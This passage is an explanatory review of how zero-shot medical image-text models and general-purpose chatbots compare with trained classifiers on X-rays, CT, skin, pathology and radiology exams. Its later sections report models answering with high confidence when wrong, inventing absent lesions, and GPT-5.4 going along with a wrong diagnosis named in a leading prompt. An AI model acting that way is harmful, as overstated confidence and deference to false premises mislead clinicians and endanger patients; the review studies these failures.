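Fine-tuning the general-purpose model does not always make the comparison more informative. In *LLM is Not All You Need*, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model, with a single pass through the training images. It scored 0.55 on skin lesions and 0.37 on lung disease, below the untuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on both. Gemma 3 is much smaller than Gemini, and one pass was probably too little training, since the researchers got far better results from another Gemma model after ten passes on a separate task with diabetes records.

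A fair comparison would use the same labelled images to train the network and to choose the chatbot's prompt, examples and cutoff. Khalafi and colleagues partly did this by using labelled images to choose their prompt, but they used only about 60 for that, compared with about 1,800 to train the network.

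## Medical image-text models against trained classifiers

The strongest evidence for doing without labels comes from contrastive models trained on medical images and doctors' written descriptions of them. Radiology departments routinely produce such pairs, since every scan gets a written report. If a model can learn enough from those reports, a hospital can skip the labelling and query the model about any disease the reports mention.

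### CheXzero and chest X-rays

CheXzero, released in September 2022, set the pattern for later models. Tiu and colleagues built it by further training OpenAI's CLIP on 377,110 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection. They paired each X-ray with the "impression", the short summary in the radiologist's report.

The first test of CheXzero used 500 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, part of the public CheXpert collection. The task covered collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), an enlarged heart, consolidation, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and fluid around them (pleural effusion). CheXzero's mean AUROC across the five conditions was 0.889. DenseNet-121, a standard network trained on CheXpert's labels, reached 0.902, and DAM, the top trained model in the CheXpert competition, reached 0.931. GLoRIA, an earlier image-text model, reached only 0.534 when used without labels.

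The gap between CheXzero and DenseNet-121 is small for a test of this size. For consolidation alone, the 95 per cent confidence interval around CheXzero's score runs from 0.823 to 0.947. DAM's lead is harder to attribute to chance, but the trained networks had learned from Stanford's own X-rays, while CheXzero's training images came from elsewhere.

The second test used 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection that radiologists had annotated. The comparison classifier was CheXNet, a network trained on PadChest.

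| Finding | CheXNet (trained), AUROC | CheXzero, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Consolidation | 0.840 | 0.871 |
| Atelectasis | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| Pneumonia | 0.806 | 0.789 |
| Lesion | 0.707 | 0.651 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.873 | 0.766 |
| No finding | 0.871 | 0.755 |

CheXzero scored higher than CheXNet on three of eight findings, the result highlighted in the abstract. Those three leads are small, though, and two of CheXNet's leads are large. Across the eight findings, CheXNet averages 0.842 and CheXzero 0.811. The CheXNet figures appear to come from an earlier publication, so the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same images.

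Pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can be an emergency, so a drop from 0.873 to 0.766 would matter in practice. The low score for "no finding" is a problem for any department that wants software to set normal X-rays aside. Wording may partly explain that score, because Tiu and colleagues built the negative sentence by putting "no" in front of the label, which here would give "no no finding".

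The method is attractive because users can ask about any finding, but its accuracy varies by finding. On PadChest, CheXzero reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on 6 of the 57 findings with more than 50 cases each, and stayed below 0.70 on 19. Tiu and colleagues point out that the model can't be expected to recognise a disease that the training reports never mention, and may do badly if the reports describe a disease without using its usual name.

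CheXzero's performance on the Stanford images was not significantly different from that of three radiologists, with a mean Matthews correlation of 0.523 for the model and 0.530 for the radiologists. This result depended on averaging the output of ten versions of the model, saved at different points in training. The best single version had a Matthews correlation of only 0.473 and an AUROC of 0.878.

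Later work has hardly changed the mean AUROC. MedSigLIP, an image-text model that Google released in July 2025, was trained on far more varied medical data. Its scores in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) average to an AUROC of 0.885 on the same five conditions, measured on 518 CheXpert images. MedSigLIP is more useful overall because it is a single model, whereas CheXzero combined ten, and it also handles skin, eye and tissue images. On these X-rays, however, it is no more accurate than CheXzero and still less accurate than the trained networks of 2022. Its AUROC for fractures was lower, at 0.708.

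### Chest and abdominal CT

The boldest claim for image-text models comes from Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), who report in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* that their model, CT-CLIP, surpasses trained classifiers on CT scans. They collected 25,692 chest CT scans with reports from a hospital in Istanbul, trained CT-CLIP on the pairs, and tested it on 18 abnormalities using CheXzero's method of opposed sentences.

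The trained classifier in the comparison was CT-Net, which another group had designed for chest CT. The trained version was not available, so the team retrained the network on the Istanbul scans. To get the labels this required, they annotated 1,000 reports by hand, trained a language model on them, and used it to label the rest.

CT-CLIP's mean AUROC was 0.102 higher than CT-Net's on held-out scans from Istanbul, where CT-CLIP did better on all 18 abnormalities. Its lead was also large on two American collections, at 0.085 and 0.087.

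However, the trained network's scores were very low, which the size of the margin doesn't show. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list these scores next to those of their own model, ViSD-Boost, in *Boosting Vision Semantic Density with Anatomy Normality Modeling for Medical Vision-language Pre-training*. They took the CT-CLIP figures from the preprint and left out two of the abnormalities, so the differences don't exactly match those in the journal version.

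| System | Uses labels for the task? | Istanbul, AUROC | RAD-ChestCT (US), AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | Yes | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| CT-CLIP | No | 0.733 | 0.632 |
| CT-CLIP with an added classification layer | Yes | 0.761 | 0.647 |
| CT-CLIP fine-tuned on labelled sentences | Yes | 0.760 | 0.657 |
| ViSD-Boost | No | 0.790 | 0.694 |

On the American scans, the trained baseline had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Hamamci and colleagues defend their choice of baseline by saying that the retrained network's scores are comparable to those in the original CT-Net study, but a system this weak poorly represents what a hospital could buy or build.

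Errors in the automatic labels can't be the main reason for the trained classifier's weakness, because the two fine-tuned versions of CT-CLIP learned from the same labels and beat the zero-shot version on both sets of scans. Labels helped when the model already had good image features. Zero-shot CT-CLIP outperformed a weak trained classifier but lost to better ones, which had also benefited from training on reports.

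Hamamci and colleagues write that none of these systems, even the fine-tuned versions, is good enough for clinical use. Other teams have also raised the scores on these scans. *Towards Scalable Language-Image Pre-training for 3D Medical Imaging* (2025), for instance, reports an AUROC on RAD-ChestCT 4.3 points above the previous best.

ViSD-Boost's main test was on abdominal scans, which show more anatomy and in which disease may occupy a tiny part of the volume. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a bladder stone fills less than a thousandth of it. They trained the model on scans and reports from 64,476 patients and tested it on 3,459 others for 54 diseases of 15 organs. ViSD-Boost averaged an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.733 for a trained classifier.

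Cao and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training scans that didn't carry over to new patients. They take the result as evidence of a clear advantage for image-text models. That conclusion looks too broad, because in their own table the trained classifier beat seven of the nine image-text models, including a version of CLIP adapted to CT, which scored 0.684. Only ViSD-Boost and a close relative, fVLM (0.813), did better.

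Besides language, both models use software that outlines each organ, and both match each organ with the report sentences that describe it. When Cao and colleagues removed this organ-by-organ matching and their other additions, the AUROC on their validation scans fell from 0.825 to 0.709. A trained classifier given the same organ outlines might have improved as much.

The classifier's results by organ also suggest that something went wrong in its training. It reached 0.939 on the oesophagus but 0.515 on the lungs, where the adapted CLIP scored 0.883. As with CT-CLIP, training with labels worked well when it started from better image features. Cao and colleagues fitted a classifier for eight liver diseases to ViSD-Boost's image features, and it reached an AUROC of 0.881, while the original trained classifier had averaged 0.789 on the liver.

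### MedGemma and MedSigLIP across specialties

Google's medical models cover more kinds of image than CheXzero or CT-CLIP. MedSigLIP is a contrastive model, and MedGemma is a chatbot that uses MedSigLIP's image encoder and comes in two sizes, with 4 billion (4B) and 27 billion (27B) parameters. The table gives their zero-shot results from *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (*Nature Medicine*, October 2026). The chest X-ray results are F1 scores averaged over several findings, and the rest are accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last column shows whether the training data included other images from the same source.

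| Test | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Source in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, CheXpert | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.37 | No |
| Chest X-ray, ChestX-ray14 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 | No |
| Tissue slides | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Skin | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Retina | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |

Medical training clearly helped, as both versions of MedGemma did better than the untuned Gemma 3 model of the same size on every test in the table. But the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was still ahead on skin images. The paper compares MedGemma with other image-text models and the table includes no trained classifier, so these results can't settle whether MedGemma could replace one.

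The MedGemma technical report compares MedGemma 4B's scores with published scores for specialised models on two image collections absent from its training. On one set of chest X-rays, MedGemma detected pneumothorax with an accuracy of 0.86, against 0.89 for the specialised model. The gap in F1 score was wider, at 0.60 against 0.73. On slides of bowel tissue, MedGemma had a weighted F1 of 0.33, against 0.97 for Virchow, a model built for pathology. MedGemma reached 0.95 after Google's team fine-tuned it on labelled slides, so its low score came from using it without that training.

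Google's researchers caution that a task-specific classifier on the image features may do better than sentence matching, and their figures for MedSigLIP indicate roughly how much better. They compared sentence matching with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on a frozen model's image features. They also fitted linear probes to the features of older Google models that specialise in skin or pathology. All scores are AUROCs.

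| Task | MedSigLIP, zero-shot | MedSigLIP, linear probe | Specialised model, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 skin conditions | 0.851 | 0.881 | 0.843 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 0.759 | 0.857 | – |
| Tissue type, 16 classes | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.947 |
| Cervical dysplasia, three classes | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.898 |
| Mean of eight pathology tasks | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.897 |

Labels helped most in grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The five grades run from none to proliferative, and the differences between neighbouring grades may be hard to describe in a sentence. In pathology, labels helped slightly on average, but sentence matching did a little better than the probe on four of the eight tasks. The specialised pathology model beat zero-shot MedSigLIP on all eight. The skin result best supports replacing trained classifiers, since MedSigLIP without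 labels slightly outperformed a classifier trained with labels and built on a dermatology model.

Other teams' broad models performed less well zero-shot. GenMedCLIP, from *MedicalNarratives* (2025), averaged 33 per cent on a benchmark that spans most kinds of medical image, ahead of BiomedCLIP's 28 per cent. The October 2026 model in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* scored 0.460 zero-shot on one set of retinal photographs, while a linear probe on its features reached a balanced accuracy of 0.712. Every model compared in that paper scored low zero-shot on a 19-class test of tissue images.

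### Skin lesions and the benign answer

MedGemma scored 72 per cent on skin images from a source that its developers had also used for training. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on four other skin collections, with 13 to 17 per cent on three of them and 47 per cent on the fourth. The number of possible answers probably differs between tests, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

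In the same study, the researchers tested whether the image encoder was at fault. They gave MedSigLIP, which supplies MedGemma's image features, the same list of diagnoses and had it match sentences to images. It beat MedGemma on all four collections, by ten percentage points on average. MedGemma evidently loses some of the information the encoder picks up before it produces a written answer. This is relevant to the wrist study, in which Haupt and colleagues blamed the image encoders of GPT-4o and its rivals but could not inspect them.

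MedSigLIP was right about 24 per cent of the time on Derm7pt, which is too low for clinical use. BiomedCLIP and DermLIP, a contrastive model for dermatology, scored about the same. The modest ResNet-50 that Frederickson and colleagues trained on other images named the lesion type correctly in 54 per cent of Derm7pt cases, though the list of possible types may have been different.

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) tested several contrastive models on the simpler task of distinguishing melanoma from harmless moles, using three collections of dermoscopic images. Each model first scored the image against a list of visual features that dermatologists look for. A language model then made the diagnosis from the features that passed a threshold. With CLIP or BiomedCLIP in the first step, the system frequently answered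 "benign", and its sensitivity was poor. In the polyp study, CLIP had made the opposite mistake and flagged every image. A badly placed cutoff could produce either error, but missing melanomas is more dangerous because patients with cancer are sent home.

Models adapted to dermoscopy did much better. With one of these, ExpLICD, the two-step system beat a trained network by about 8 percentage points of balanced accuracy on one collection, 5 on another and 1.5 on the third. The two-step system itself needs no training, as Patrício and colleagues stress, but other researchers had already fine-tuned ExpLICD on dermoscopic images with a fixed set of concepts.

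The trained network was also a weak baseline. It was a concept bottleneck model, which must reach its diagnosis through the same kind of feature list and gives up some flexibility to be easier to explain. For two of the three collections, it had only 160 and 346 training images.

### Whether reports count as labels

These "zero-shot" models are trained on diagnoses written in radiology reports. A radiologist who writes "no pneumothorax" records the same fact as an annotator who enters a zero in the pneumothorax column, and MIMIC-CXR contains reports on 227,835 examinations.

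The labels for trained classifiers often come from reports. Radiologists supplied 27 per cent of PadChest's labels, and a network trained to read reports supplied the rest. In the CT study, CT-CLIP was trained on the full sentences of the Istanbul reports, and CT-Net on 18 yes-or-no labels from the same reports. The study therefore compared two ways of using radiologists' findings, and both systems depended on having them.

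Tiu and colleagues would answer that using reports takes less work, because they already exist, whereas building an automatic labeller takes expertise. This was a good argument in 2022, but language models have weakened it. *More performant and scalable* (Li, 2025) describes using one to extract yes-or-no diagnoses from CT reports on a large scale. *A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* (2025) used GPT-4o to answer 14 questions about each report, and a radiologist who checked 840 of the answers found 94 per cent correct. A hospital can now get decent labels from its reports with little work, and if it has no reports, it can't train a model on either the text or the labels. That leaves the clinic that downloads a finished model and has neither reports nor labels of its own.

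Some newer image-text models require no labels from users, but their developers relied on extracted labels to train them. Li first trains the image encoder as an ordinary classifier, then matches scans with reports, and the kidney cancer model was trained in the same order. For ViSD-Boost, a language model first classified every organ in every report as normal or abnormal.

In other specialties, the training text may itself be derived from labels. Public collections of retinal photographs seldom include written reports, so *A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)* (2023) turned category labels into descriptions, using what eye doctors know about each disease. Google's team wrote captions for tissue images from slide records and from annotations of small areas. For the skin test, they chose the 79 conditions because these also appeared among the classification labels in the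 training data. This makes MedSigLIP's good zero-shot results on skin and tissue less surprising.

Developers also use labels to choose between versions of a model. Tiu and colleagues state that their method "requires no labels except for testing", but they checked CheXzero against CheXpert's labelled validation images after every 1,000 batches of training. They used those checks to set the learning rate and batch size and to pick the ten versions for the final average. The validation and test images both came from Stanford. They acknowledge this repeated use of labels in their discussion of limitations.

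Hamamci and colleagues tried seven phrasings of their sentences and kept the one with the best classification scores, a comparison that required labelled scans. Google's team adjusted the mix of MedSigLIP's training data based on its validation scores on chest X-rays, pathology, skin and diabetic retinopathy, the same areas they later tested. Choosing a version this way takes far fewer labels than training a network, and it doesn't teach the model what a disease looks like. But a clinic that picks a model, a phrasing and a threshold without labelled images should expect somewhat lower scores than these papers report.

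### The case for training on labels alone

In *A Reality Check of Vision-Language Pre-training in Radiology*, Silva-Rodríguez, Dolz and Ben Ayed (2025) tested whether training chest X-ray models on report text has any advantage over training them on labels extracted from reports. They extracted the labels with language software, trained an image-only network on them, and compared its features with those of image-text models. The label-trained network was highly competitive.

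The image-only network's advantage came partly from access to more data. Existing image-text models for chest X-rays rely on one collection of reports, MIMIC-CXR, and cannot easily use collections that come only with labels, such as CheXpert and PadChest. An image-only network can learn from all of them at once. Adding labels to image-text training with one popular method biased the model towards the diseases on the label list, and it did no better on new diseases than a model trained with plain CLIP.

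These tests mostly measured how well the features worked with a few labelled examples added. The main attraction of image-text models is that users can ask about a disease nobody has labelled, and testing that requires a separate experiment. Earlier papers had tested it with COVID-19, because the models' training data predated the disease, and had reported success.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found those tests too easy. The models only had to tell COVID from one other class, and the descriptions of COVID listed lung changes that the training reports already mentioned and that also occur in other diseases. With four classes to choose from, the image-text models failed to tell COVID from other lung conditions. The image-only network can't process text descriptions, so the researchers averaged its stored patterns for the lung changes that COVID causes and compared new X-rays with that average.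 This method did better than the image-text models.

Their explanation is that zero-shot performance depends on how often a concept appeared in the training data. This fits CheXzero's results on PadChest, where the model was excellent on a few findings and close to useless on others. It also weakens the case for using these models where no classifier exists, since a disease too rare for anyone to have labelled is likely to be rare in the training reports as well.

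## Newer models on expert cases and published benchmarks

Many tests of newer general-purpose models include no trained classifier. In some, researchers compare the model's score with one that another team published for a specialised system. This gives a rough idea of the gap in performance, but the images and questions usually differ. Other tests compare the model with doctors who read the same cases. These tests can suggest whether the model might help where specialists are scarce, but not whether a trained classifier would do better.

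### Scores set beside other papers' scores

*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with GPT-4o, which had done no better than chance on images of children's wrists. Neither model received any worked examples. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, and a follow-up required it to choose one lettered answer.

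GPT-5 improved most clearly on mammograms (breast X-rays). The team wrote multiple-choice questions from the records of EMBED, a large American collection, and balanced them so that each possible answer was correct equally often.

| EMBED question | GPT-4o, % correct | GPT-5, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density | 24.3 | 56.8 |
| Distorted tissue | 20.0 | 52.5 |
| Mass | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| Calcification | 44.3 | 63.5 |
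| Malignancy | 42.5 | 52.8 |

The density question had four options, so GPT-4o's 24.3 per cent was about chance, and GPT-5 scored more than twice that. On malignancy, which matters more to patients, GPT-5 was still far below the 82.3 per cent published for Mammo-CLIP, a model built for mammograms. On two other collections, GPT-5 scored 55.0 and 58.2 per cent on malignancy, compared with published scores of 79.7 and 82.0 per cent for specialised networks.

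These gaps are only approximate, as Florea and colleagues point out. They tested GPT-5 on their own selection of EMBED images, while the specialised models had been trained and scored under other procedures. The question format also differed, since GPT-5 had to answer with a letter and had no threshold to adjust.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Florea and colleagues balanced theirs, but the specialised models may have been tested on a different mix. A 30-point difference between two papers could therefore be much smaller or larger if the models were tested on the same images.

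GPT-5's malignancy score looks poor even without a comparison. One of the paper's sample questions is whether the finding suggests malignancy, which has a yes-or-no answer. If the two answers were equally common, guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o's 42.5 per cent would then be worse than guessing, so the question may have had more than two options. In that case, GPT-5 did somewhat better than it seems.

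Progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was also uneven. On brain tumour scans, GPT-5 averaged 43.7 per cent and GPT-4o 41.5 per cent, although the researchers had already selected slices through the middle of each tumour. On blood cells, GPT-5 scored 75.2 per cent and GPT-4o 80.0 per cent. GPT-5 gained 29 points on the reasoning part of an expert-level test that combines images with written case histories, but it also gained 26 on the text-only version. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better handling of the text.

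A study of bone tumours is more informative because it reports sensitivity and specificity. *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization*, published in May 2026 by a team made up mostly of radiologists in İzmir, covers five models and 3,646 X-rays from a public collection, half of them showing a tumour. The models received each X-ray with the patient's age and sex, and had to report whether there was a lesion and whether it was benign or malignant. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published sensitivities.

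| Model | Sensitivity for any lesion | Specificity | Malignant tumours called malignant (of 228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 66 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.82 | 0.53 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 0.20 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 194 |

ChatGPT 5.2 got useful information from the X-rays, detecting lesions with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but it failed to label 162 of the 228 malignant tumours as malignant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught most of them by calling about half of all the X-rays malignant, and its F1 score implies that only about one in nine of those calls was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite bias on X-rays of children's wrists, so a hospital can't assume that a model family has the same bias across versions or body parts.

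The paper concludes that ChatGPT 5.2 is still inferior to supervised networks, citing earlier studies in which those networks had accuracies and AUROCs above 0.79. ChatGPT's accuracy was 0.80, but the earlier studies used other images and often other tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which system is better. The malignant tumours that ChatGPT missed are a stronger reason not to rely on it.

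### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built a test from deliberately difficult cases and gave it to both doctors and models. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues described the first version in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* in September 2025. Two radiologists picked 50 of the cases colleagues had sent in: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each had one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The lab does not publish the images, to keep them out of training data.

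Every reader had to name the single most specific diagnosis, with no patient history and no list of options. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The team tested each model three times through its standard web interface in August 2025.

| Reader | Score, % | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 83 | 75–90 |
| Four trainees | 45 | 39–52 |
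| GPT-5 | 30 | 20–42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 19–39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23 | 14–33 |
| Grok-4 | 12 | 6–19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0–3 |

More reasoning time barely raised GPT-5's score. Through its API, the model scored 25 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting and 26 per cent at the highest, while the average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

The result shows how far these models were from specialists on hard cases. The gap may be different in routine work, where most scans are normal or show common diseases. The result also reveals little about trained classifiers, because the test covers so many diseases, in every part of the body, that most of them could not have taken it.

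Datta and colleagues also read the explanations that the models wrote, and sorted the mistakes into types. All the examples come from GPT-5.

| Group | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Missing a visible abnormality | Overlooked the ballooned end of a ureter bulging into the bladder |
| Perceptual | Reporting an abnormality that isn't there | Described cysts in normal kidneys in the same case, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
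| Perceptual | Putting a finding in the wrong place | Found a cyst in the chest but did not place it in the right atrium of the heart |
| Interpretive | Misreading a correct finding | Noted a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Interpretive | Settling on a diagnosis too early | Took an inherited brain malformation for damage to the brainstem, and stopped there |
| Communication | Contradicting its own description | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

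They add four biases familiar from research on doctors. One is a pull towards common diagnoses. GPT-5 tended to explain unusual chest images as pneumonia or a blocked lung artery, perhaps because public image collections contain so many examples of both. Another is being swayed by the wording of the task. In one foot case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal joins between bones but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis.

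Datta and colleagues consider missed findings especially common, but they give examples of the error types, not counts. They also describe the patterns as tendencies rather than established causes. A model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so the table is a better guide to the errors a user will see than to their causes.

Two months later, on 20 November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model had scored 51 per cent on the same 50 cases in a single run. Through the API, it averaged 57 per cent over three runs, with scores between 52 and 60. It correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a folded bowel.

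Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29 per cent, but the claim that it overtook the trainees is less certain. The September paper reports an overall trainee score of 45 per cent, but its trainee scores for CT (57 per cent), MRI (58) and X-rays (53) average 56. These overall scores of 45 and 56 per cent can't both be right. If the higher one is correct, Gemini 3 Pro was only about level with the trainees.

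The lab released version 2 in mid-2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results. Each reader now rates confidence in every diagnosis from 0 to 4, and may answer "I don't know" without losing points. A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong.

The maximum score for the 200 cases is 2,000 points, so a correct answer at full confidence must be worth 10. Suppose two models each diagnose 100 cases correctly at full confidence. The first gets the remaining 100 wrong, also at full confidence, and scores zero. The second answers "I don't know" to those 100 and scores 1,000. Plain accuracy would rate them the same, although only the second can be trusted when it reports full confidence.

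The radiologists scored 988.7, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who always answered at full confidence would need to be right about 75 per cent of the time to match the radiologists' score and 69 per cent to match Claude's. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and was nearly level with the experts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to refer to a radiologist.

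According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much higher had they declined more cases. The problem was worst among open models and those trained for medicine, which attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. A department that wanted to act only on a model's confident answers would therefore first have to check that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Claude Fable 5's lead on the weighted score suggests that confidence sometimes does, which is an improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro's stated confidence in the wrist study.

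### A board examination with and without its images

When a case includes a written history, a model may also work out the answer from the text instead of the images. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested this by giving four models 327 image-based questions from four years of the exam, once with the images and once without. Only members of the Japanese radiological society can access the questions, so the models are less likely to have trained on them.

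| Model | Text only, % correct | With images, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 85.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5 | 70.9 |

Both Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher with the images than without them. GPT-5.1 also scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). All four models achieved most of their score without the images.

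To check whether the content of the images was responsible, the team also gave the models questions from the 2025 examination with images from other questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 of 94 questions correctly with the right images, 72 with no images and 65 with the wrong ones. If the mere presence of an image improved its performance, the wrong images should have helped too. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 75, 76 and 71 correctly under the same three conditions, so the right images did not improve its score on this subset.

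Five radiologists who had just passed the 2025 examination scored between 65 and 83 per cent, with an average of 72. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88 per cent, higher than all of them. It also beat their average without the images, scoring 77 per cent, so some of its lead came from the text of the questions rather than from reading scans. The comparison is rough because the doctors reconstructed their answers from memory three months later, and experienced radiologists had to agree on the correct answers because the society does not release the official ones.

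A model can choose the right diagnosis even when it reads the scan poorly. In one question, a pregnant woman had an ovarian mass, and the scan showed a nodule in the cyst wall that looked like cancer. All four models chose the correct, benign diagnosis, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 placed the mass on the wrong side. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why the nodule was probably benign. When two radiologists rated the models' descriptions for 2025, they marked 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's 94 as poor and 34 of GPT-5.1's. The most common fault across all the models was describing a lesion that did not exist.

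General-purpose models did far worse on a simulated British radiology examination. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which a company presents its own radiology model, found that none of them passed a single sheet of questions. The marking may explain part of the difference, because another language model graded the answers and the company's estimated pass mark was well above the roughly 50 per cent that human experts would have set.

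### Neuro-VL and the value of hospital archives

Makers of general-purpose models have little access to the scans that hospitals keep. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such scans help by training Neuro-VL on more than 900,000 head and neck CT and MRI examinations from Michigan Medicine, each with its radiologist's report.

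In the first of two main training stages, the team trained an image encoder to match scans with reports, much as in CheXzero, though this encoder takes in an entire examination with hundreds of slices instead of one picture. In the second, they connected the encoder to Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and trained the combination on questions and answers that GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

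The test had 31,975 questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it indicated. The scans came from later examinations at Michigan and from 24 public collections. The test covered 17 combinations of task and image source. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model of March 2026, on 16 of them, by 15.9 percentage points on average. Its average lead over Gemma 4, an open model from Google, was 16.9 points. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was wider on scans of children, where Neuro-VL answered 89 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 62 per cent.

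Some of that lead may come from Neuro-VL's familiarity with the question format. GPT-5 models wrote the multiple-choice questions for scans that had reports, and Neuro-VL had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions produced in a similar way. This concern is weaker for the 22 public collections without reports, where the team derived the answers from diagnostic labels and lesion outlines.

Neuro-VL was also less affected by misleading prompts. On 320 normal examinations, GPT-5.4 did not report a serious abnormality 88 per cent of the time when the question was neutral, but only 51 per cent of the time when the question assumed an abnormality at a particular spot. Neuro-VL stayed at 96 to 97 per cent. In a second test, on 246 scans with a known tumour or stroke, the prompt named a diagnosis. GPT-5.4's answer matched the true diagnosis 99.6 per cent of the time when the prompt named the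 correct one and 44.5 per cent of the time when it named a wrong one. The corresponding figures for Neuro-VL were 95.1 and 90.2 per cent.

This resistance came from training. Early versions of Neuro-VL had also accepted false assumptions, so the team added examples in which the correct response was to contradict the question. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score with a correct hint is a reason for caution about other studies, because a prompt that mentions the suspected disease can make a model look much better at reading scans than it is.

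The study did not compare Neuro-VL with a trained single-task classifier, so it doesn't show whether Neuro-VL could replace one. Neuro-VL scored 23 points higher than its closest rival, an earlier neuroradiology model called NeuroVFM. But NeuroVFM can only write findings, so GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions from its text. All the scans were also old, and Zhao and colleagues have only begun to study how clinicians work with the model. Neuro-VL appeals to hospitals because anyone can download it and use it without labels or reports of their own.

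Most medical models have not repeated this success. *Sage-Med* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) compared 77 general-purpose and medical models with the laboratory's new medical model and found that existing medical models trailed general-purpose ones on 29 of 31 public image benchmarks. But the new model averaged 57.7 per cent on private test sets from 14 hospitals and institutions, against 51.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Medical training can therefore still help, but a medical model will not necessarily beat a current chatbot.

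### The newest models and the lag behind them

Tests of the GPT-6, Gemini 4 and newest Claude models on medical images had begun to appear by November 2026. The most informative is about congenital heart disease (structural heart defects present from birth) and, unlike most tests in this section, includes a trained classifier.

*CHD-Bench* (Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model control of 3D Slicer, a program for viewing scans. The model could scroll through slices, rotate the heart and measure distances, taking up to 75 actions per case, before it reported which defects were present. The test covered 247 CT and MRI scans and 38 kinds of defect. The scores are F1, averaged so that rare defects count as much as common ones.

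| System | Public CT scans (110) | Public MRI scans (51) | Private CT scans (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| MedicalNet (trained classifier) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

All three commercial models beat the trained classifier on every set of scans, and each scored more than twice as high on the public CT scans. But the trained classifier was a weak baseline. The team kept the MedicalNet network frozen and, for each set, fitted a simple classifier for each defect on top of it. They trained on two-thirds of each set, which was only 34 to 73 scans, and some defects occurred in only one to three patients.

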